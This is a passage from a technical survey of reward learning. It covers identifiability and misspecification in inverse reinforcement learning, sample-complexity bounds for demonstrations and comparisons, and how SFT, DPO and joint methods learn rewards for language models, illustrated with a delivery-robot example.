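Going to the door and staying there is optimal under all four rewards, so a robot that knows only that the expert is optimal can't tell them apart. A Boltzmann expert reveals more, because under the zero reward it would choose every action with equal probability at every step. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the familiar example of a constant reward wrongly suggests that the problem is always hopeless. Doubling the reward also changes the probabilities, although a robot that doesn't know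 β can't distinguish a doubled reward from a doubled β. The expert would behave exactly the same under the shaped reward as under the true one, so no number of demonstrations in this yard would rule out the shaped reward.

### What each kind of data can settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward are undetectable from each kind of data. Besides potential shaping and rescaling, their results involve three other changes:

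- Redistribution changes the rewards for the different possible results of an action but keeps their average the same. For example, suppose the gate to the door jams half the time. A reward of 5 for getting through and −5 for getting stuck has the same average as a reward of 0 for both.
- An optimality-preserving change picks any new value for each state, then any rewards for which the best actions achieve that value and the others fall short of it.
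- A monotonic change keeps the order of the rewards for single steps, and here it must also keep zero at zero.

The table gives the results for unlimited data. "Full" trajectories begin at a possible starting state and run to the end of the task, or forever if it has no end. Fragments can begin anywhere and have any length. A step is unreachable if no trajectory from a starting state can include it, and impossible if it can't occur at all.

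| Data | Changes that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Optimality-preserving changes |
| Trajectories from that policy | The same, with the optimal actions fixed only in the states visited |
| Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy policy, β known | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Trajectories from either of those policies | Potential shaping, redistribution, and any change to unreachable steps |
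| Exact returns of full trajectories | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every start, and any change to unreachable steps |
| Boltzmann comparisons of full trajectories, β known | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every start, and any change to unreachable steps |
| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments, β known | Any change to impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of full trajectories | At least rescaling, potential shaping with the same Φ at every start, and any change to unreachable steps |
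| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Any change to impossible steps, plus at least rescaling and at most monotonic changes, depending on the task |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles between full trajectories | Rescaling, potential shaping with the same Φ at every start, and any change to unreachable steps |

The row for exact returns is the closest to numerical ratings. If each rating also includes an unknown constant, the ambiguity is the same as for Boltzmann comparisons of full trajectories.

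Comparisons can detect when reward is redistributed between an action's possible results, because they concern recorded events. If a gate may either open or jam, an expert deciding whether to try it can respond only to the average reward of the two results. A person who watches a recording of each can say which is better.

Comparisons between fragments reveal even more about the reward, because potential shaping changes the fragments' returns by different amounts when they end in different states. Suppose one clip shows a single step from the yard to the door, and another shows a single step spent in the yard. Under the true reward, people would choose each clip half the time, but under the shaped reward they would nearly always choose the first.

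This advantage depends on people judging a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead. Potential shaping and redistribution don't change a clip's regret, so if this proposal is right, comparing clips leaves the same ambiguity about the reward as watching a Boltzmann expert.

Oddly, the table also shows that noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. If the owner picks route A over route C 73% of the time and β is 1, w₁ is 1, but if the owner always picks A, w₁ could be any positive number. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. A learner can't infer the size of w₁ from percentages this way without information about how much attention people paid to each pair.

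They also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out some reward functions that the other can't. But they suggest collecting data from several environments instead, because within one environment most kinds of data seem to leave similar ambiguities.

### A second environment or a deadline

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that explains a maximum causal entropy policy π:

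r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward function, and v is then the soft value of each state under that reward. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values of v. The expert's choices show the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows, but not how to divide it between the two.

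Observing the same preferences in a second environment, or at a second discount rate, can distinguish between rewards that explain the original behaviour equally well. The true and shaped rewards make identical predictions at γ = 0.9, but suppose a more impatient person, with γ = 0.5, also wants only to be at the door. Under the true reward, moving there from the yard is worth 1 and waiting a step is worth 0.5, so a Boltzmann expert moves 62% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the values are 9 and 4.5, and the expert moves 99% of the time.

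Cao and colleagues prove that expert policies under two sufficiently different environments or discount rates determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when shaping with one potential in the first environment changes the reward in the same way as shaping with another potential in the second, because the shaped and original rewards then fit the data equally well. If the environments are almost alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. The method also assumes that both demonstrators want exactly the same things and that the learner knows their discount rates.

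A single environment can be enough if the task has a deadline. With one step left, nothing follows the action, so the expert considers only the immediate reward. In the yard, an expert with the true reward would then be equally likely to move or stay, while one with the shaped reward would almost certainly move.

Kim and colleagues studied when a maximum-entropy expert's behavior determines the reward in environments without randomness. They draw a graph in which each point is a state paired with an action, and arrows show which pairs can follow which. If every point is reachable from every other, behavior under a long enough deadline determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. A single action that leaves the state unchanged makes the graph aperiodic, so they advise a neuroscientist who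 wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stand still.

The yard and door pass this test because the robot can stay in either place. Suppose instead that it has to alternate between them, with a choice of actions at each. Adding 0.9 to every reward in the yard and subtracting 1 from every reward at the door would not change its behaviour, because the discounted changes cancel every two steps. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions, where the expert's actions must also have sufficiently varied effects. If the next state were random whatever the expert did, nobody could learn which states the expert likes.

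### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is usually harmless if the robot will do the same task in the same environment. Potential shaping and redistribution never change which policy is best in that environment, so any reward that fits a Boltzmann expert perfectly leads to the right behaviour.

Error-free comparisons reveal only how the owner ranks outcomes, which may not determine the best choice when outcomes are random. Suppose the owner ranks the delivery routes A, C, B, D, from best to worst. The weights (1, −1.5) and (1, −3) both give this ranking. If a new shortcut results in route A two thirds of the time and route D otherwise, its average reward is 0.17 under the first weights and −0.33 under the second. Route C has a reward of 0 under both, so the robot should prefer the shortcut to route C only under the first weights. Asking the owner to compare gambles would settle this,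 though people may find those questions harder.

The ambiguity is more dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose that, while the gate still jams half the time, the robot infers a reward of 5 for getting through it and −5 for getting stuck. It behaves perfectly until somebody oils the gate. Every attempt then succeeds and earns 5, so the robot walks back and forth through the gate forever, because doing so is worth 23.7 from the door, compared with 10 for staying there.

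Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average under the new ones. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Restricting rewards to states and actions rules out redistributing reward among next states, but the problem remains because Cao and colleagues' formula still contains the old transition probabilities. Changing only where the robot starts is safe if the data have determined the expert's policy in every state.

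With finite data, there may also be states that the expert never visited. Gleave and Toyer note that the reward functions still consistent with the data may imply different best actions in exactly those states. A robot can ask for comparisons that cover them, but answering takes more mental effort from the person.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

The usual response to ambiguity is to collect more data or add assumptions until one reward remains. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead keep every reward that fits the data and choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. The loss depends on how the reward will be used. For planning, it is the return lost by following the chosen policy instead of an optimal one.

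Suppose the robot has to estimate the average reward of the shortcut, given that w₁ is 1 and w₂ is between −3 and −1. The answer lies between −0.33 and 0.33. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0, which can be wrong by at most 0.33. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward function that fits these constraints could be wrong by as much as 0.67.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates the difference in return between two policies. It finds the smallest and largest differences that the data allow, reports the midpoint, and gives half the gap between them as the greatest possible error. It can use comparisons together with demonstrations known to be within a given distance of optimal. Each kind of data restricts the rewards to a convex set, so both searches are convex optimization problems.

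In a small simulated test, a person called Alice valued three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. By these values, the true difference between two driving policies was 0.39. One demonstration and five comparisons were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL estimated 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. This is half the 1.64 worst-case error of an arbitrary choice. The robot still can't tell which policy Alice prefers, because the range includes both negative and positive values, but the main benefit is that it can detect that it needs more feedback.

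Rob-ReL also treats each piece of feedback as certain. A single wrong comparison could rule out the true reward, or even every candidate reward, whereas under a Boltzmann likelihood it would only lower the true reward's probability. The worst-case approach is most useful for ambiguities that more data can't resolve, because a Bayesian robot can resolve those only by relying on its prior.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

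The identifiability results assume that people behave as modelled. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward leads to the wrong policy. They found that any departure from the perfect-expert model can do so, while the Boltzmann model allows many departures as long as, in every state, the person sometimes takes each action and most often takes the best ones.

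Suppose the delivery robot's owner dislikes trampled flowers but misjudges the robot's width, and so crosses the flowerbed on four trips out of ten. The inferred w₂ is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. Its magnitude may be wrong, but its sign is right, so the robot will avoid the flowers. If the owner crosses on six trips out of ten, w₂ becomes 0.41 and the robot will favor routes through the flowerbed. After a thousand trips the standard error is 0.06, and more data narrows the estimate further around a wrong value.

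If the robot also needs to rank suboptimal policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy.

All three models require the right discount rate and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that nearly correct values do not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They use a distance between rewards that ignores potential shaping, redistribution and scale. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in either the discount rate or the transition probabilities, the distance can reach 0.5. They describe rewards at that distance as nearly orthogonal, though by their formula the angle is 60 degrees.

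A variation on the yard and door shows how this happens. Suppose moving to the door gives a reward of 900, each further step there gives −100, leaving gives −1,000, and staying in the yard gives 0. At γ = 0.9, the later penalties at the door total 0.9 × 100/(1 − 0.9) = 900 after discounting, which cancels the gain. The person is therefore indifferent and chooses at random. A robot that assumes γ = 0.89 infers that the reward is zero everywhere, since that also predicts random choices. But at γ = 0.89 the later penalties total only 809, so under the true reward, going to the door and staying there is worth 91 more than staying in the yard.

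The example is contrived, because large gains and losses have to cancel almost exactly. The theorems cover the worst case over all rewards, and they don't establish how often a plausible reward causes such trouble. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might help, provided that the true one stays in the set. They also prove that, for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, no guarantee holds if the observed policy can contain errors, however small. This is partly because their distance ignores scale. Somebody who slightly likes the door and somebody who slightly dislikes it behave almost identically, yet their rewards are as far apart as possible by this measure, even though confusing the two would do either person little harm.

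Some researchers have accounted for people's biases by adding particular ones to the model by hand, and others have tried to learn the model of behaviour from data. Either approach can work if evidence from outside the demonstrations shows which bias is present. But as Skalse and Abate report, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to infer both the reward and the bias from a single set of data.

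For example, if the owner crosses the flowerbed on six trips out of ten, the Boltzmann model requires βw₂ = 0.41. The owner might enjoy crossing, with β = 1 and w₂ = 0.41, or might dislike it and tend to do the opposite of what he or she wants, with β = −1 and w₂ = −0.41. The two explanations are equally simple and fit every trip equally well.

Comparing recorded routes would help here, because the owner would not have to steer. But learning from comparisons and ratings also depends on a model of the person, and that model can fail in other ways, such as when the rater misses the flowerbed in a video or becomes stricter over time.

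### How many demonstrations

Even if the model is right, a learner has only finite data. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies a learner that is given situations and a demonstrator's response to each. It is also given N candidate rewards, one of which is the true reward. Each candidate scores responses from 0 to 1, but the learner is never given the true scores. It must achieve an average score at most ε below the demonstrator's, except with a small probability δ. The demonstrator's own average is at most Δ below the best possible.

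For a learner that gives one response, they quote an upper bound from Joshi and colleagues (2026), which is proportional to

[log N + log(1/δ)] / ε + Δ [log N + log(1/δ)] / ε².

With an optimal demonstrator, Δ is 0 and only the first term remains, so halving ε doubles the number of demonstrations needed. With an imperfect demonstrator, the second term can dominate, in which case halving ε roughly quadruples the number. For N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the first term is about 990, and at Δ = 0.1 the second is about 9,900. Both figures omit constant factors. Chakraborty and Ma prove a lower bound showing that the slower rate is unavoidable in general.

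The difference arises because an optimal demonstrator always gives a best response. One demonstration therefore rules out every candidate reward that scores another response higher. An imperfect demonstrator sometimes gives a worse response, so one demonstration can't rule out a candidate by itself, and the learner has to rely on how often each response occurs.

Their example has one situation and two responses, a and b, only one of which is right. The demonstrator gives the right one with probability ½ + 2ε. A learner that guesses is right with probability ½, which is 2ε lower, so to do better it has to find out which response the demonstrator favours. With ε = 0.01, the demonstrator gives one response 52% of the time and the other 48%. A learner that picks the more common response needs about 1,700 demonstrations to be right 95% of the time.

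A learner that may give two responses, and is judged by the better one, can simply return both. It needs no demonstrations in this example. In general, allowing k responses, with k at least 2, reduces the requirement to the order of

[log N / log k + log(1/δ)] / ε,

whatever the demonstrator's quality. If the learner must match the demonstrator under all N candidate rewards at once, the saving from log k can disappear, but the faster dependence on ε remains. None of this helps a delivery robot that can take only one route.

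### How many comparisons

For comparisons, the width of the likelihood gives a good idea of the rate. If the owner compares routes A and C n times, the standard error of the estimated w₁ is about

1 / √(n β² P(1 − P)),

where P is the probability of choosing A. At β = 1 and w₁ = 1, getting this down to 0.1 takes about 510 comparisons, and halving it takes four times as many. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan proved a general result of this kind in 2023. With d features, the squared error of the maximum-likelihood weights shrinks in proportion to d/n, but only in the directions that the comparisons cover. El Asri and colleagues found the same dependence on d and n for scores.

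When two routes differ greatly in reward, the size of the difference is harder to estimate, but it is easier to tell which route has the higher reward. If w₁ is 5, estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 15,000 comparisons, because the owner almost always gives the same answer. However, a single answer ranks the two routes correctly 99% of the time. If w₁ is 1, a majority vote needs about ten answers to be right 95% of the time.

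*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the number of comparisons needed in terms of margin and connectivity. Margin is the difference in reward between the two options in a comparison, and connectivity is how well the compared pairs link all the options together. The paper studies a common way of creating comparisons, which is to generate m candidates and pair the best with another one. Changing m moves margin and connectivity in opposite directions.

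In the simplest version, the best candidate is paired with a fresh random one. If no single response is very common, the reward that fits these comparisons is

r(y) ≈ (m − 1) log F(y) + constant,

where F(y) is the share of random responses that y equals or beats. The margin between a response at the 90th percentile and a median one is 0.59 for m = 2 and 4.1 for m = 8. The model expects the better one to win 64% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. But the chance that the winner comes from the lower half falls from 25% to 0.4%, so the data contain almost no comparisons between two mediocre responses.

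Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large m when labels are scarce and a small m when generating candidates is the bottleneck. They also suggest widening the margin between the responses whose order matters most by generating more responses that fall between them. Their analysis assumes that the judge always identifies the best candidate, which is harder for a person with eight candidates than with two.

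The fitted margins depend on m and on which responses were generated. They would be the same if the best response were only slightly better than the rest, so they don't measure how strongly anyone prefers it.

### Why the rates don't give a ranking

The number of demonstrations needed from an optimal demonstrator grows as 1/ε, and the number of comparisons as 1/ε², but this doesn't show that demonstrations are better, because ε means different things in the two cases. For Chakraborty and Ma's learner, ε is how far its score may fall below the demonstrator's, and it can score that well without finding out which reward is true. In the calculation for comparisons, ε is the error in a weight, which the robot may not need to know precisely. The bounds also describe the set of possible rewards differently, by the number of candidates for demonstrations and the number of features for comparisons.

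The faster rate disappears if the demonstrator is imperfect. If Δ is 0.3, a learner that exactly matches the demonstrator's average score can still be 0.3 below the best possible score. Comparisons can reveal a better response that the demonstrator never gave, but the number of comparisons needed depends on which pairs people see, so a poor selection of pairs can cancel any advantage. The formulas also count each demonstration and each comparison as one item, although a careful demonstration may take minutes and a comparison of short clips only seconds.

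## Demonstrations and judgements in training language models

The standard recipe for training a language model uses both demonstrations and comparisons. After learning to predict ordinary text, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns from demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or other models compare pairs of the model's answers. Only the comparisons are used to learn a reward in this recipe, but demonstrations could be used too. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a review from October 2026, covers several methods that do this.

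### Text as a Markov decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as an MDP that lacks only a reward function. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end. If the text so far is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next text is certain to be "The color of the sky is". The policy is the language model itself. The discount factor is often 1, since a lower one would favour short answers.

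Known and deterministic transitions remove one difficulty of IRL. The learner doesn't have to estimate what its actions will lead to, and it can generate as many trajectories as needed without a robot or a simulator. Because the transitions are deterministic, the 2008 maximum-entropy formula and its causal version agree.

The sum over all possible answers remains. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^102 possible answers of 20 tokens. The backward pass made road maps manageable because many routes pass through the same junction, whose value it computes only once. It doesn't help with text, because the state contains everything written so far. Once two answers differ in one token, they never reach the same state again, so listing the states is as hard as listing the answers.

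### Fine-tuning as maximum likelihood

The probability that a language model gives answer y to prompt x is the product of its probabilities for each token, so

log π(y | x) = Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

SFT adjusts the model to maximise the average of this quantity over the demonstrations, which is maximum likelihood. It doesn't have to sum over all possible whole answers, because the network normalises its probabilities one token at a time, over 128,000 options. But it fits a policy directly and doesn't produce a separate reward function.

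A language model trained to copy an expert's actions directly learns from the demonstrators' partial answers but has to continue its own. One mistake can lead to text unlike anything in the demonstrations, where further mistakes are more likely. Sun and van der Schaar cite a 2011 result that if a copied policy errs on a share ε of the expert's states, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε. If the learner could get the expert's advice on its own states, the number would grow as Tε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 tokens, these rates give 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring constants.

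It is unclear how much this matters for text. The October 2026 review cites a recent proof that exactly minimising the SFT loss gives a guarantee that doesn't get worse as answers get longer. But nobody can ensure that training a neural network reaches the exact minimum, and the review found no studies of how the remaining error affects the guarantee.

### A reward inside the fine-tuned model

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that SFT is a special case of IQ-Learn, the IRL method that trains a single network to output Q-values. They treat the numbers that a language model computes for each possible next token as Q-values. As in soft value iteration, log π(a | s) is then Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the soft value. Without discounting or a penalty on rewards, IQ-Learn's objective for one demonstrated answer of H tokens is

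Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀).

The sum subtracts the soft value of every state after the first, and the last term subtracts that of the first. The finished answer has a soft value of zero. Pairing each remaining V(sₜ) with the Q-value from the same state turns the objective into

Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

which is the SFT objective.

The proof is correct but less surprising than it sounds, because it drops IQ-Learn's penalty on large rewards, the only part of the loss that linked the Q-values of one state to those of the next. The result could equally mean that IRL without a prior on rewards is only imitation.

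To get a reward for each token, Li and colleagues use the relation

log π(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

The log-probability of a token is therefore its reward plus a potential-shaping term, which doesn't change the optimal policy. But SFT doesn't determine V, because adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the tokens in a two-token answer have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so their log-probabilities are −0.22 and −0.69. If V is zero everywhere, these are also the rewards. If V is instead 3 after the first token, the rewards are −3.22 and 2.31. Both sets of rewards have the same total and fit the demonstrations equally well, so the data don't determine how the reward is divided between the tokens.

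Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most the error in the policy divided by a number μ, which measures the curvature of the penalty on rewards. This bound is useful for IRL with such a penalty, but the equivalence with SFT assumes no penalty, which makes μ zero and the bound infinite.

Using log-probabilities as rewards has a practical problem too. They are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total and the policy learns to stop early. Li and colleagues therefore save a copy of the model halfway through SFT and define the reward as

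r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s).

A token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second half of training gets a reward of 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.1 to 0.05 gets −0.69. In one illustration, a correct calculation of overtime pay was changed to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward.

They fine-tuned four models on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset of answers written largely by other language models. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward on the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the results with the SFT model's. The table shows average win rates over three sets of test prompts, with ties counted as half a win. GSIL is another method that uses only demonstrations and the model's own answers.

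| Model | Reward for each token | Same reward, given at the end | GSIL | Without subtracting the halfway model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 59.7% | 58.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.4% | 54.8% | 55.2% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3% | 47.9% | 56.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.1% | 62.7% | 59.4% | 49.2% |

The method consistently improved on SFT. Giving the reward token by token helped Mistral a lot but added only one to three points for the other models. The last column uses the reward that the theory provides, and the result was worse than SFT alone. The fine-tuned model is already the best policy for that reward if the objective includes the usual entropy bonus, so there is little reason to expect an improvement. The gain seems to come from the halfway model, which lets reinforcement learning push further in the direction that fine-tuning was already moving. Including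 an estimate of V in the reward also lowered win rates, by about 2 to 9 points, which makes sense if SFT leaves V arbitrary.

### Why the sum cancels for comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual objective of RLHF, which is to maximise the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, typically the SFT model. (Most papers write β for λ.) The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. The best policy for this objective is

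π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the normalising sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), but it is the same for every answer to one prompt. When a person compares answers y₁ and y₂, the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in reward, and Z(x) cancels:

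r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = λ log[π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − λ log[π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)].

DPO substitutes this difference into the loss for comparisons and adjusts the policy directly. Suppose λ is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the first answer and halved that of the second. The implied difference in reward doesn't depend on any other answer. It is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, so under the preference model people would prefer the first answer 80% of the time.

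For a demonstration, the log-likelihood is

log π(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/λ − log Z(x).

A demonstration gives only one answer, so Z(x) does not cancel. Writing the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, turns the right-hand side back into log π(y | x), and maximizing that is SFT. Learning a separate reward function requires estimating how Z(x) changes with the reward. The gradient is the same as in maximum entropy IRL, namely the gradient of the demonstration's reward minus the average reward gradient over the policy's own answers. The learner therefore has to generate new answers, and keep the policy close to optimal for the current reward, throughout training.

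DPO's shortcut can produce a model that gives answers the reference model never gives. Suppose the reference model gives answers 1 and 2 with equal probability and never gives answer 3, and people prefer 1 to 2. The loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of answers 1 and 2, so driving the probability of answer 2 to zero minimises it, even if the model then gives answer 3 nine times in ten. The formula for the best policy rules this out, because an answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, but DPO doesn't enforce that formula for answers missing from the data.

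The evidence on whether this matters in practice is mixed. In a test cited by the October 2026 review, GPT-4 compared DPO with RLHF on prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. RLHF won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. Sun and van der Schaar's survey also reports that RLHF can do better when carefully tuned, but that DPO is more stable and less prone to overoptimisation.

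DPO's implied reward was also poor at ranking other models' answers. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward function gives the better of two answers a higher score, its accuracy was 51.2%, barely better than guessing. An ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons reached 71.2%.

### Learning a reward from written answers

A separate reward function, which SFT doesn't provide, can score new answers during reinforcement learning and pick the best of several answers when the model is in use.

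Sun and van der Schaar (2024) call the general approach Alignment from Demonstrations in *Inverse-RLignment*. They show that SFT minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrators' answers to the model's, which heavily penalises the model for assigning very low probability to answers the demonstrators give. The reverse divergence penalises the model for giving answers that the demonstrators would not. Suppose doctors answer a question either with a short list or with a long explanation, and the model can't reproduce both styles well. SFT will push the model to cover both, which may produce poor mixtures, while the reverse divergence allows it to use only one.

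Minimising the reverse divergence requires the probability that the demonstrators would have given the model's answer, which nobody knows. As in GAIL, a classifier can estimate it. If D(y | x) is the classifier's probability that an answer came from a demonstrator, the reward is

r(x, y) = log D(y | x) − log(1 − D(y | x)).

For a perfect classifier, this equals the logarithm of the demonstrators' probability divided by the model's.

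Training the classifier and the policy against each other is unstable and takes a lot of compute. A classifier trained once can also reward the wrong thing, for example a superficial habit of the demonstrators instead of the quality of their answers. To address these problems, Sun and van der Schaar train a fixed classifier to distinguish the SFT model's answers from those of the model before fine-tuning. They then use it to pick the best of several answers, and report strong results on the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. A perfect classifier would give log π_SFT(y | x) − log π_initial(y | x), which is the reward in *Beyond Imitation* except that the initial model replaces the halfway one. Both methods therefore reward what changed during fine-tuning, although their justifications differ.

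Another IRL method that the October 2026 review describes keeps updating the reward. The reward model learns to score each demonstration above the policy's own answer to the same prompt, using the loss for comparisons. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy, and the two steps repeat. The test started from a version of Mistral 7B that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat, a large set of machine-written conversations, and the IRL method used the same conversations. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, the model improved from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN, which applies DPO's shortcut to the same artificial comparisons, reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second. With only 80 questions, the difference between the two methods after one round could be chance, but SPIN's later drop is too large to be.

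#### Eight features and two audiences

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, a method whose reward is simple enough to inspect. PARED describes each answer by eight numbers: its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's answers. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's output, and PARED retrains the classifier as the policy changes.

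Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written to HH-RLHF prompts, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own reward. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
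| SFT | 79.0% | – |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| DPO, with demonstrations as the preferred answers | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |

PARED worked best when added to SFT rather than replacing it. Maximising the two scores directly made the SFT model worse, so the demonstrations provided information that the scores lacked, presumably how much of each quality suits each audience. PARED's advantage over DPO is less certain, because the 95% intervals overlap. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than SFT even without fine-tuning first, at 64.6% compared with 57.9%.

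DPO received only the demonstrations and the model's own answers, so this doesn't test demonstrations against human comparisons. PARED also depends on a model that can already score helpfulness and harmlessness, so it still relies on earlier judgements, though it needs no new ones.

In a separate test, classifiers of this kind did much better at spotting demonstrations than at choosing between answers. The classifier scored a random demonstration above a random answer from GPT-OSS-20B 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it picked the best of 16 answers from that model, the judge preferred the classifier's choice to a random one only 58% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar. The tasks also differ, because the features that distinguish GPT-5.1 from another model may not distinguish that model's good answers from its bad ones.

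### Training on both at once

In the standard recipe, demonstrations and comparisons influence the model at different stages. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, instead fit one reward function to both. Their method, AIHF, maximises

α · (log-likelihood of the demonstrations) + (log-likelihood of the comparisons),

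where the policy in the first term has to be the best one for the current reward, and α sets the weight on demonstrations. Both parts of the gradient contrast two answers. For a comparison, they are the preferred and the rejected answer. For a demonstration, they are the demonstrated answer and one that the policy has just generated.

Li and colleagues explain the advantage with a prompt that has only two possible answers. The table shows the probability of the first answer under each method. The first two rows are their examples, and the third follows from the same formulas.

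| Demonstrations of answer 1 | Comparisons won by answer 1 | SFT | Standard recipe | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 6 of 10 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The standard method multiplies the SFT probabilities by the exponential of the reward learned from comparisons. In effect, this adds two separate estimates of the reward without weighting them by how much data each is based on. Ten observations can therefore outweigh a hundred, and two sources that both give a probability of 60% combine to give 69%. Joint training instead estimates one reward from the pooled observations.

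This argument assumes that the goal is to reproduce how often people favour each answer. If the goal is to give the better answer as often as possible, 0.69 is an improvement on 0.60. The uneven weighting is a more convincing objection, because it can make the model favour an answer based on very little data.

In another of their examples, the demonstrations cover only 45 of the 50 possible answers. SFT gives the other five a probability of zero, and multiplying by the reward can't change that, whereas joint training recovers all 50 from the comparisons. A real language model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but it may generate an unusual answer too seldom for reinforcement learning to find it.

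Li and colleagues tested AIHF on language models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, using 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. AIHF eventually scored higher than the standard recipe at both sizes, and the larger model also stayed closer to its starting point. However, the demonstrations were the answers that an existing reward model scored highest, and the same reward model scored the results. This favours a method that makes more use of the demonstrations.

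A later test in the October 2026 review avoids this problem. It used comparisons from UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4, and demonstrations from UltraChat to train reward functions for Mistral 7B. Adding the demonstrations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.2% to 72.6%. The improvement came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 56.6% to 55.4%.

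### Cost, noise and weak demonstrators

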